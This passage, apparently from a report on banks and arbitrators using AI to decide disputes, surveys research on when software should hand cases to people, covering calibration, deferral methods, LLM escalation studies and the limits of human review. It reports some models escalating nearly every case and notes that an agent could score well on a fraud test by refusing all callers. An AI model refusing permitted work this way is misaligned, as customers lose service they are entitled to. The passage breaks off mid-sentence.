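The AI Arbitrator might be capable of more than its operator permits. New laws also restrict the use of AI in arbitration, whatever its capabilities. California's Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). A Quebec court had already annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated his authority to AI.

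The California law may stop the AI Arbitrator from operating there. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an early version of the bill would have kept the tool out of California-based arbitrations. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the Association among the bill's opponents. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) says the final law leaves the line between permitted assistance and forbidden delegation unclear. A draft award that a person can rewrite could plausibly count as either.

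Even where no such law applies, a fully automated award might not be enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, said in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that enforceability under US federal law would be questionable unless a person signed off on the award.

These objections concern decisions imposed on the parties. A settlement binds them because they agreed to it, so a rule against delegating an arbitrator's decision does not by itself stop a bank from letting software make offers. The bank would still have to follow the rules on lending and on treating customers fairly. It would also have to decide how much of its money the software could commit.

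Most of today's limits inside a bank probably come from the options built into its software. A rule engine with only two codes, accept and reject, cannot propose instalments. A language model connected to the same two codes might be able to generate that option, but it cannot offer it. The customer can't tell which one she is dealing with, because both either accept or reject her claim.

The bank could test whether an agent can find a compromise by trying it on old disputes that staff settled by negotiation. It could give the agent the facts known at the time, let it ask questions and propose any terms, and have experienced staff judge whether the parties would have accepted them. If the proposals were good, the bank might let the agent offer instalments on sums below, for example, £1,000 and send anything larger to a person. If the agent kept proposing loans without asking about the customer's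 mortgage, the bank would know that giving it permission to offer terms would not be enough.

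## Can a system tell when to hand a case to a person?

Escalation is simple when a software agent follows a fixed rule, such as one that lets it offer instalments below £1,000 and requires it to send everything else to a person. It is harder when the agent must judge from the case itself whether to escalate. The agent can do this well if it can reliably estimate its own chance of being wrong. In a case without precedent, that estimate is usually missing or misleading, so a bank also needs safeguards that don't depend on it.

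### The basic rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs a bank £500 and a review by an employee costs £20. If the software has a 10% chance of being wrong, letting it decide costs £50 on average, so the review is worth paying for. At a 2% chance the average cost is £10, and the bank should let the software decide. The two costs are equal when the chance of error is 4%.

If *p* is the chance that the software is right, *W* the cost of a wrong decision and *R* the cost of a review, the bank should escalate when

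$$(1-p)\,W > R, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1 - \frac{R}{W}$$

With a threshold of 96%, the software hands a case to a person whenever its confidence is lower. C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field that grew from such work. The "reject option" is the software's option to decline a case. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the software only has to establish which side of the threshold a case is on. It doesn't need an exact probability, so the difference between 97% and 99.9% is irrelevant.

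The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a version for a reviewer who also makes mistakes. If the reviewer is right with probability *q*, escalation is worthwhile only when *p* is below *q* − *R*/*W*. With a reviewer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 96% to 86%. With one who is right 60% of the time, it falls to 56%, so software that is also right 60% of the time should decide the case itself (see Do people decide the escalated cases better?).

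### When the confidence figure is wrong

Suppose the software reports 99% confidence on a certain kind of case but is right only 60% of the time. If a wrong decision costs £500 and a review costs £20, the software calculates an expected loss of £5 and decides the case itself. The real expected loss is £200, ten times the cost of a review.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues, who found that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far off. The rule needs calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Shaikh proved that, with the threshold set correctly, the extra cost to the bank from wrong confidence figures is at most the cost of an error multiplied by the average gap between stated and true confidence. In this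 example the gap is 39 percentage points, so the limit is £195 a case, and the actual extra cost is £180.

A bank could check its software's overall calibration and still not notice that the software is overconfident on unfamiliar types of dispute. Suppose 150 of 100,000 disputes are of unfamiliar types, and the software reports 99% confidence on every dispute. If it is right on 99% of the familiar disputes and 60% of the unfamiliar ones, its overall accuracy is 98.94%, close enough to 99% that an auditor comparing the two figures would probably be satisfied.

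Confident errors also reduce the number of cases sent for review. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some of the cases that the software would get wrong the same signals as cases it would get right. When these made up 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of cases escalated fell from 47% to 37%. Because Shaikh chose the signals, the simulation shows how this can happen but doesn't measure how common it is in practice. A bank that saw its escalation rate drop might easily conclude that its software was improving.

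For a novel conflict, even the 60% figure has no clear meaning, because there is no settled answer to compare the software's output with. In such a case, the bank needs the software to report that no rule decides it, which is different from reporting low confidence.

### Detecting unusual cases

One remedy is to escalate any case that looks unlike the software's training data. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish this "novelty rejection" from "ambiguity rejection", which applies when similar cases in the training data had different outcomes. A separate filter can detect novel cases by comparing each case with old ones before passing it to the main model. Detecting ambiguous cases generally requires the main model's output.

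*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that popular methods for detecting unfamiliar cases are badly suited to the task. The researchers, from New York University and the bank Capital One, examined detectors that rely on a model trained to sort familiar cases. Some detectors measure how far a new case lies from old ones in the model's internal representation, while others measure how uncertain the model is about which label to choose. But a model trained only to tell cats from dogs need not learn what separates either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat.

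Li and colleagues trained an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether it could flag pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. It scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because its representations of cats and dogs overlapped. A detector tuned to find one kind of unfamiliar image also got worse at finding others. Larger models, more data and training on examples of unusual images did not solve the underlying problem. *CORE* (2026), which proposes a new detector, describes the same weakness in confidence-based methods, which miss unfamiliar inputs that produce confident outputs.

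These tests used images, but the argument also applies to a fraud model, which learns whatever separates fraudulent payments from honest ones. If the £50,000 payment went through a bank where customers often pay builders similar sums, the amount, the recipient's account and the login would all look normal. The new fact is that an AI agent chose the sum, and the payment record may have no field for that. The bank could add one, but only after someone there had thought of the problem. Software that reads the customer's complaint is more likely to detect the agent's role, because she will presumably mention that her agent sent ten times what she asked for.

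Detectors also flag cases that are unusual but easy to decide. A customer's first payment to Mongolia may be unlike anything in her history, yet the rules for it are clear. Each such flag takes some of a reviewer's time.

### Choosing who should decide

Chow's rule assumes one reviewer at one price. "Learning to defer" is a family of methods that train software to choose among several decision-makers, each with a fee and a record of past decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) defines the best choice as the decision-maker whose fee plus expected cost of error is lowest.

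For example, a disputes officer might charge £20 and be wrong 10% of the time on a certain kind of case, while a lawyer charges £80 and is wrong 2% of the time:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Officer's fee plus expected error | Lawyer's fee plus expected error | Send to |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £70 | £90 | Officer |
| £2,000 | £220 | £120 | Lawyer |

Montreuil and colleagues also let the software choose what information the expert receives. The software might fetch the log of the customer's AI agent before a lawyer sees the case, if the log is expected to reduce the lawyer's errors enough to justify obtaining it.

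To estimate the 10% and the 2% that the method depends on, developers need past cases with known correct outcomes and a record of what each expert decided. Neither exists for the first dispute of its kind. The software would have to rely on the lawyer's record in other disputes, and skill at applying contract terms may be a poor predictor of how well the lawyer would divide a loss that no contract mentions. A bank would probably do better to name the person who takes such cases, as DTCC in effect did when it gave one executive the authority to waive Robinhood's charge.

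### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that holds even if the software's confidence scores are inaccurate. The bank sets aside, say, 1,000 disputes with known outcomes that weren't used to train the model. For each one, it measures how badly the correct outcome fitted the model's output, then finds the level of misfit that only 5% of the disputes exceed. When a new dispute arrives, the software keeps every possible outcome whose misfit is below that level. If exactly one outcome remains, the software applies it. If several or none remain, a person decides.

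The list of outcomes kept will include the correct one at least 95% of the time. A poor model produces longer lists and more work for staff, but the guarantee still holds. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to provide error guarantees for software that can decline cases. It also describes the trade-off between how many cases the software declines and how many errors it makes on the rest.

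The 95% figure is an average over all cases, including those sent to people. If the software decides half of the cases and all the misses fall in that half, it could be wrong on 10% of its own decisions. It could also be wrong on every dispute of an unfamiliar type that makes up 0.15% of the total without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also requires new disputes to come from the same source as the 1,000 old ones. A distribution shift, such as the change in UK reimbursement rules, breaks that assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds when the bank most needs it.

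### Fixed triggers

A bank can also require a person to decide any case with a feature that is easy to check, such as a large amount or an action that nobody can undo. This rule doesn't require an estimate of confidence.

A bank can derive an amount trigger from Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case. If a wrong decision costs the whole sum in dispute and a review costs £20, the bank should escalate the £80 coat only when the chance of error exceeds 25%, and the £50,000 payment when it exceeds 0.04%. No one could credibly estimate an error rate as low as 0.04% for an unfamiliar case. If the bank distrusts any estimate below 1%, it should escalate everything above £2,000.

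Irreversible actions should trigger a handoff to a person because errors cost more when they can't be undone. If the bank can recover 90% of a mistaken £500 refund, the error costs £50, and the software can decide unless its chance of error exceeds 40%. But recovering the money doesn't always reverse the harm if the customer needed it sooner.

Triggers miss anything their designers didn't list. Suppose a popular AI agent overpays by £90 for each of 20,000 customers. The total is £1.8 million, but a trigger for disputes of £2,000 or more would miss every one. A second trigger that counts similar complaints in a week would catch them. Triggers also send people many large, routine payments. Regulators have begun to set some triggers themselves (see How should authority and responsibility be divided between people and systems?).

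### How language models decide whether to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) test this behaviour most directly in *Act or Escalate*. They asked eight language models to predict decisions that people had already made, and then either to implement each prediction or to escalate.

For the loan approval task, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju sampled 20,000 applications to LendingClub, a US lender, half accepted and half rejected. A model might be told, for example, that an applicant wanted $12,000 to consolidate debts, had worked for five years, and had a credit score of 712 and debts amounting to 14.3% of income. It also received a hint from a simple statistical model, such as that 91% of applicants with scores above 700 had been approved. Three other tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer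 would prefer. They separately reported a fifth task, about whom a driverless car should save in an accident.

The hints let them vary how accurate a prediction was likely to be and see when each model switched from escalating to acting. They fitted a straight line to the results and found the accuracy at which a model would escalate half the time:

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
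|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even with a perfect prediction. Neither size nor developer explains the pattern, since GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, from the same family, differ by 38 points. The instructions in these runs gave no costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. But at a bank where an error costs £500 and a review costs £20, GPT-5-mini would usually act on a decision with a 60% chance of being right, while GPT-5-nano would usually escalate it.

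DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hints and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied accuracy of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its implied accuracy was as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. Neither error was visible in the average, as in the example of the 100,000 disputes.

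They then told two of the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which puts the correct threshold at 75%, and measured how often each made the cheaper choice:

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

More reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B decide when to escalate. Its predictions improved, but it also escalated fewer cases. It needed both the costs and enough reasoning to work out what they implied.

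Training worked best. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected cost of acting and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time at cost ratios from 2 to 50, and also on the film task, which they had left out of the training.

Without the hint, the model's score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training taught the model to apply Chow's rule but not to estimate *p*, which it would have to do in a novel conflict because no hint is available.

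On the driverless-car dilemmas, the six models that took part escalated between 68% and 100% of the time, with or without a hint. This suggests that language models can recognise a choice between two harms and leave it to a person. However, every question made the dilemma obvious by stating who would die. A bank would receive the £50,000 payment case as a complaint about a transfer, and the agent would have to find the competing claims itself.

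The loan results also measure agreement with LendingClub's past decisions, not whether those decisions were fair or the loans would have been repaid. The study covered only yes-or-no choices with known, fixed costs, and none of its eight models was among the strongest available in autumn 2026. A newer model might have a more sensible threshold, but a bank would have to measure it, because thresholds varied unpredictably between models in the same family.

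### Noticing that information or a rule is missing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents notice that they can't finish a task without help. It uses programming and database tasks with missing information, ambiguous requests or contradictions, and the agents can ask a person questions at any time. Given complete information, agents solved 75% to 89% of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to decide what to ask and when, they solved 4% to 24%. Training one model with rewards for asking the right questions improved its judgment. But the person in this test knew every missing answer, whereas a bank employee facing a novel conflict has only the authority to decide.

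A study of content moderation comes closer to separating the two situations. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) let a language model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" when asked whether a post broke a rule. "Inconclusive evidence" is for missing facts, such as an unclear video frame, and "inconclusive definition" is for cases that the written policy doesn't cover. They then trained a second, simpler model to predict whether the first was right, using its answers and other signals, including the probability it gave each answer. This reduced the combined cost of errors and reviews compared with existing ways of estimating confidence. They also found that asking the language model to reason step by step inflated its confidence.

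A bank could copy the fourth answer by sending a dispute with missing delivery records to someone who can obtain them, and a dispute that falls between "authorised" and "unauthorised" to someone who can set policy. The second model would still be weakest on new kinds of gap, because it too learns from past cases with known answers.

Escalating can also be the right answer when the rules are clear. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) adapts the simulated bank from τ-Banking so that the caller is trying to commit fraud. The correct outcome may be to refuse, escalate or leave the account as it is, and it can depend on something the caller did earlier in the conversation. An agent that escalates may also have to give the right reason to pass, because a wrong one could mislead the employee who takes over.

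Four agents handled between 49% and 65% of the 107 tasks safely, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did best. These are preliminary figures from one attempt per task, graded by a language model. The agents received the relevant policies. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%. The test included no honest customers, so an agent could score well by turning everyone away. A bank would also need to know how often the same agent refuses genuine requests.

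### Requiring evidence before automating

All of these methods start from the individual case. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation*, instead asks whether the bank's evidence is good enough to let software decide a whole group of cases.

Staff check a random sample of payments, including some that the software would have approved on its own. Fraud may come to light only weeks later, so results are delayed. The bank calculates an upper bound on the error rate for payments with low fraud scores, then adds an allowance for possible changes since the sample was taken. It automates approvals only if the total stays within a limit chosen in advance. All other payments go to staff.

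In one example, 85 of 6,643 audited online payments were fraudulent. This put the upper limit on the fraud rate at 1.906%, just inside the permitted 2%, with no allowance for change. The software approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Staff decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the approved payments, 41 (1.48%) later turned out to be fraudulent.

The allowance for change has to come from somebody's judgment. Deng proved that without some assumption about it, no procedure can guarantee today's error rate, because the records available would look the same whether every payment approved today was honest or every one was fraudulent. The results depended heavily on this assumption:

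| Data | Automated, assuming no change | Automated, if risk may rise each period by 2.5% of the limit | Reviewed by people, assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop payments | 84.4% | 5.4% | 24.1% |
| European card payments | 67.4% | 5.4% | 46.0% |
| Bitcoin transactions | 81.3% | 59.5% | 43.1% |

The first and last columns add up to more than 100% because staff also audit automated payments. A period was a day for the shop payments and an hour for the card payments, so the rows aren't directly comparable. No single allowance suits every bank. When Deng raised the allowance to 10% of the limit, automation stopped completely on all three sets of data, but on a fourth, synthetic applications for bank accounts, 99.2% of decisions were still automated. That result failed a requirement Deng had set in advance for the method to pass.

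Counting errors can also hide how much money they involve. Among automatically approved card payments, fraud's share of the total value was about three times its share of the number of payments. For Bitcoin, fraud's share of the value was much smaller than its share of the number. Referring payments above a set amount to a person would therefore be more useful for cards than for Bitcoin.

Deng simulated the audits on public datasets and assumed the fraud labels were correct, so the percentages indicate how the method behaves but don't predict results at any particular bank. For novel conflicts, the random sample may be more useful than the statistics. If 0.15% of disputes are of unfamiliar types, a sample of 6,643 would contain about ten of them. They would barely affect the error rate, but an employee reading those ten might notice that no rule fits, even if the software hadn't flagged them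 as unusual.

### When there are too few reviewers

Chow's rule takes no account of how many cases staff can handle. Suppose a bank has 2 million disputes a year, and 240,000 of them have a chance of error above 4%. If its staff can review only 100,000, it has to raise the cut-off, perhaps to 10%. The bank is then acting as if a review cost £50, which is 10% of the £500 loss from an error. A case with a 6% chance of error goes to the software at an expected loss of £30, although a review would cost £20. The gap between £50 and £20 is a fair argument for hiring more reviewers.

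*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) presents a method that assigns cases jointly, within each expert's capacity, instead of choosing the best expert for one case at a time. It tests the method on fraud detection with simulated expert decisions.

Audits use the same staff as other reviews. For the shop payments, with a three-day delay in results, Deng found that when the bank audited 5% of payments, people had to review 27.0% of all payments, because the bank had too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, but auditing 30% increased it to 37.6%, because audits then made up most of the reviews.

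The average caseload is a poor guide to how many staff a bank needs. People reviewed 46.0% of the card payments on average, but a team able to review half of them would have had more cases than it could handle in 40.8% of the periods Deng simulated. Novel conflicts are also likely to arrive in clusters, as disputes over cancelled holidays did in 2020, and they take longer to decide than ordinary cases.

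Leaving a case in the queue also favours one of the parties. Until someone reviews the £50,000 payment, the software's default either freezes the remaining £20,000 or leaves it available to the firm. If the queue is four days long on Tuesday, that default will still apply when the customer's Friday deadline passes.

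## Do people decide the escalated cases better?

Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but the bank gains only if those reviewers decide better than the software. The evidence, most of it from lending, is mixed. People tend to improve on a model's recommendation when they have information the model lacks, and to do worse when a case is complicated or they are tired. Researchers have rarely tested people on disputes without a correct answer.

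### Lenders with a slider

A supplier that ships goods before the customer pays is in effect lending money. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta ran an experiment with 428 such lenders, all subscribers to Credit2B. The platform's neural network scores each business customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. The average lender had more than 7,000 customers, too many to study one by one.

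On 30 November 2018 Credit2B gave a random half of the lenders a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit, and asked them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other half saw only the recommendation, and neither group knew about the experiment. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues compared each lender's actual lending with the model's recommendation. The gap grew 18% more among lenders with the slider. Their total lending didn't clearly change, so they had mostly moved credit from some customers to others.

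Over the next two months, payment defaults fell 13% more among the lenders with the slider. "Default" here meant a bill that was on time one month and up to 30 days late the next, which is much milder than never paying. The effect depended on the type of customer:

| Customers | Payment record with the slider, compared with the model's limit alone |
|---|---|
| Public companies | No clear difference |
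| Private firms with social media accounts | No clear difference |
| Private firms without social media accounts | Better |
| Customers that many lenders compete for | Worse |

A model has little data on a private firm with no social media accounts, but the firm's supplier may talk to it every week. In one comment on file, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to allow 45 days from the start.

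Some lenders may have deliberately accepted late payment from contested customers to win sales, since orders grew 68% more among lenders with the slider. The model predicted only whether a customer would pay on time, but the lenders also cared about revenue. A disputes officer who is also trying to keep a customer from losing her house could likewise look careless to an auditor who counts only the bank's losses.

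The experiment compared more discretion with less, so it doesn't establish whether people or the model would do better alone. Costello and colleagues did not register their customer groups in advance, so some of the differences between the groups are more likely to be due to chance. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

### Loan officers who overrule the model

Later results are less favourable to people. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about 30 minutes and makes the final decision.

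Chen and colleagues compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' changes increased profit in 52% of cases, but on average they reduced it by about 0.5% of the amount borrowed, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000 yuan.

This average may be unfair to the officers because it leaves out the loans they refused, and so any large losses they prevented by rejecting loans the AI had recommended. The company had brought officers back partly because the AI was rejecting too many applicants, and the AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the officers approved. For those loans, the comparison relies on an assumption about what the company would otherwise have earned, although a different assumption led to the same conclusions.

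The study found that officers added more value when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower or why the borrower was being sued. They added less when they had personal ties to the borrower, when they were behind their colleagues on approvals, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse on more complex cases, where the borrower had loans elsewhere or worked in an industry the officers didn't know.

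In July 2024 the company began explicitly weighing default rates when it evaluated officers. Afterwards, officers' use of this softer information added more value and most of the conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and tiredness did more damage. The better incentives apparently made officers try harder but didn't make difficult files easier to understand.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found the same weakness in a randomised experiment on car loans. Loans assessed by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates than loans assessed by people. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans grew riskier and more complex, people's results became much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable.

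This is awkward for a bank that escalates its difficult cases. A person may well do worse than the software when a case is difficult because the file contains 40 variables that point in different directions, but has an advantage when the file omits something a phone call would reveal. The £50,000 payment is difficult mostly because of missing information, at least until the bank has to decide who should bear the loss.

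Officers can also learn to judge better when to overrule an algorithm. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026), Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. They did not overrule it much more often than other evaluators, but their overrides were more accurate because they could spot cases where the factors contradicted each other. Together, people and algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. According to Lu, the algorithm was already highly accurate, so the gains came from a small number of corrections.

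### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a system's output without checking it adequately. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned of problems. When the computer failed to give a warning, the students using it noticed 59% of the problems, while students without a computer noticed 97% of the same problems.

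Language models may strengthen this bias because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those using GPT-4. Current models would probably solve that problem, but they could still mislead a reviewer on a harder one.

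A bank can't detect automation bias by counting overrides alone. If the software is right in 98% of cases and a reviewer agrees with it in 98%, the reviewer may be excellent or may be approving almost everything unread. The bank could find out by taking 50 old cases with known outcomes, replacing the software's answer with a wrong one, mixing the cases into the reviewer's work and counting how many errors the reviewer catches. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, EthicAI, a UK company that assesses firms' AI, recommends that reviewers in critical cases form their own view before they see the system's recommendation.

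Fatigue changes a reviewer's accuracy during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.74% of normal scans early in the morning but only 71.70% late in the morning. Mou and colleagues built software that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and sends that expert fewer cases when it drops. In tests on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the software outperformed methods that treat the expert's skill as constant.

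The experts in those tests were simulated, and none of the tasks came from banking. The method also depends on finding out fairly soon whether the expert was right, which a bank can't do in a novel conflict. A bank could still avoid assigning such cases at the end of a shift. Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added less value at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner, although complexity had a larger effect.

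The software's choice of cases can also affect reviewers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested three methods that hand difficult cases to a person. In one set of chest X-rays, only about 3% of the training images belonged to the rarer class. When set to hand over about a tenth of all images, the methods passed on between 38% and 48% of the rare ones, so a reviewer would see a much higher proportion of rare images than the full set contained.

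Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Those who received a very lopsided mix made more mistakes on the common type than people with a balanced mix, perhaps because they became suspicious of long runs of the same answer, as students do when five exam answers in a row are "B". If nine out of ten payments that reach a fraud officer really are fraudulent, the officer might start releasing some because so much fraud seems implausible. But sorting galaxies needs no expertise and has no consequences, so professional reviewers may behave differently.

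Reviewers can lack time. If an employee costs £40 an hour, a £20 budget allows half an hour per review. Tasks in τ-Banking's simulated bank required about 19 documents each, so an employee reading that many would have about 95 seconds per document and no time left to call the customer. Reviewers can also lack information that colleagues have. The LME's overnight team in Hong Kong had the authority to switch off the price bands but didn't know that managers in London were considering a suspension.

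Some reviewers have time and information but no authority to depart from the system's output. An employee who can choose only between "authorised" and "unauthorised" will still select the wrong code in the £50,000 case. The bank should record that nobody with power over the result has considered the case, even if somebody has signed it.

Finally, reviewers may lose the skill that made them useful. Staff usually learn to recognise a strange dispute by handling thousands of normal ones, and software now takes many of those. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the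 drop, and a disputes officer's skill may not fade in the same way.

EthicAI proposes regular "AI-off" drills in which staff run an important process without the software. These would keep existing reviewers in practice, but new recruits would need something closer to an apprenticeship. Perhaps they could decide a share of routine disputes themselves, even though the software could decide them more cheaply.

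### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that most of these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, although research suggests that they usually can't do so reliably. He thinks the policies then do harm, because officials can adopt a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check it, and when it fails, the employee who approved the output takes the blame instead of the people who chose the system.

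Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification.

Green's evidence concerns government. A bank has stronger financial reasons to notice bad decisions when it loses money itself, but weaker reasons when the losses fall on customers. The lending studies also show that people sometimes improve decisions. This is compatible with Green's proposal, since Costello and colleagues produced the kind of evidence he wants for one task. But a bank could not use their result to claim that its disputes officers are an effective safeguard.

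Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than a "human in the loop". Another version of the article names Iosco, the international organisation of securities regulators, instead of the Board. It reports a warning that having people oversee individual outputs does not adequately manage the risks of generative AI, and that firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as they would have done before they used AI.

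The objection is partly about scale. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members thought keeping a person in the loop might become harder as firms adopt AI agents. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several firms would rather put more effort into testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. These firms would save money if regulators agreed. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one type of customer service agent at a bank.

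The Financial Stability Board still supports human review, but its June 2026 consultation, as EthicAI describes it, would have firms check whether reviewers provide effective oversight and look for rubber-stamping in their override records. EthicAI objects that the consultation includes no test for whether firms meet this standard. The section "How should authority and responsibility be divided between people and systems?" covers which forms of oversight suit which decisions.

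### The case for human judgment

Loaiza and Rigobon (2025), in *The Limits of AI in Financial Services*, argue that finance will continue to need people. They group the abilities they consider distinctively human under the acronym EPOCH, for empathy, presence, opinion (including ethical judgment), creativity, and hope (including leadership). Like Danielsson and Uthemann, they argue that AI struggles when data are scarce, and they add that it struggles in situations that depend on judgment or relationships.

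The argument in MIT Sloan's *4 human financial services activities that AI can’t do* that is most relevant to novel conflicts concerns decisions of principle. Loaiza gives the example of extending home loans to communities that banks have long excluded, with no track record to show that it is a good idea. She adds that an AI trained on the past would probably not have favoured giving women the vote, whereas a person can decide that a past pattern is unjust and act against it.

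People can do this, but that doesn't mean a particular reviewer will. Governments refused women the vote for a very long time, even though people made all the decisions. Loaiza and Rigobon describe abilities that people have at their best, whereas Chen and colleagues measured loan officers at work, who had targets to meet and were nearing dinnertime. Part of the contrast between people and automated systems has also weakened, because a language model can now argue for departing from a precedent, even if it has no authority to depart from it.

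Loaiza gives more concrete evidence about customers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that its chatbot did the work of 700 employees. In 2025 it began recruiting customer service staff again, and its chief executive said that customers must always be able to reach a person. A customer missing £50,000 may reasonably want to reach a person too. Her preference is a good reason to provide one, but it doesn't show that the person will divide the loss more fairly.

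A bank could reconcile Loaiza and Rigobon's position with the regulators' by no longer asking employees to approve thousands of routine outputs and instead giving them the time, information and authority to handle the few cases with no precedent. Whether those employees would then decide well is largely untested.

### Measuring decisions without a right answer

The lending studies scored each decision against a later outcome, such as whether a customer paid on time or how much profit a loan made. The galaxies and X-rays had correct labels, so in all of these studies researchers could tell whether a person had done better than the software. In the £50,000 case, the bank may learn next month whether the firm spent the remaining £20,000, but that won't settle whether the bank should have frozen that money.

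A bank could measure how often appeals reverse its reviewers' decisions. Suppose customers appeal 50 of 1,000 decisions and win 20. That is 40% of appeals but only 2% of all decisions, and the bank doesn't know how many of the other 950 customers disagreed but didn't appeal. The recipient of a payment may also have nowhere to appeal. An officer who always sided with the bank's own customer might therefore have very few decisions reversed while treating honest recipients unfairly.

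Consistency between reviewers is easier to test, because the bank can give two officers the same files without letting them confer. Suppose they agree on whether to freeze the money in 70 of 100 cases, and each freezes it in 60. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would still have agreed in 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

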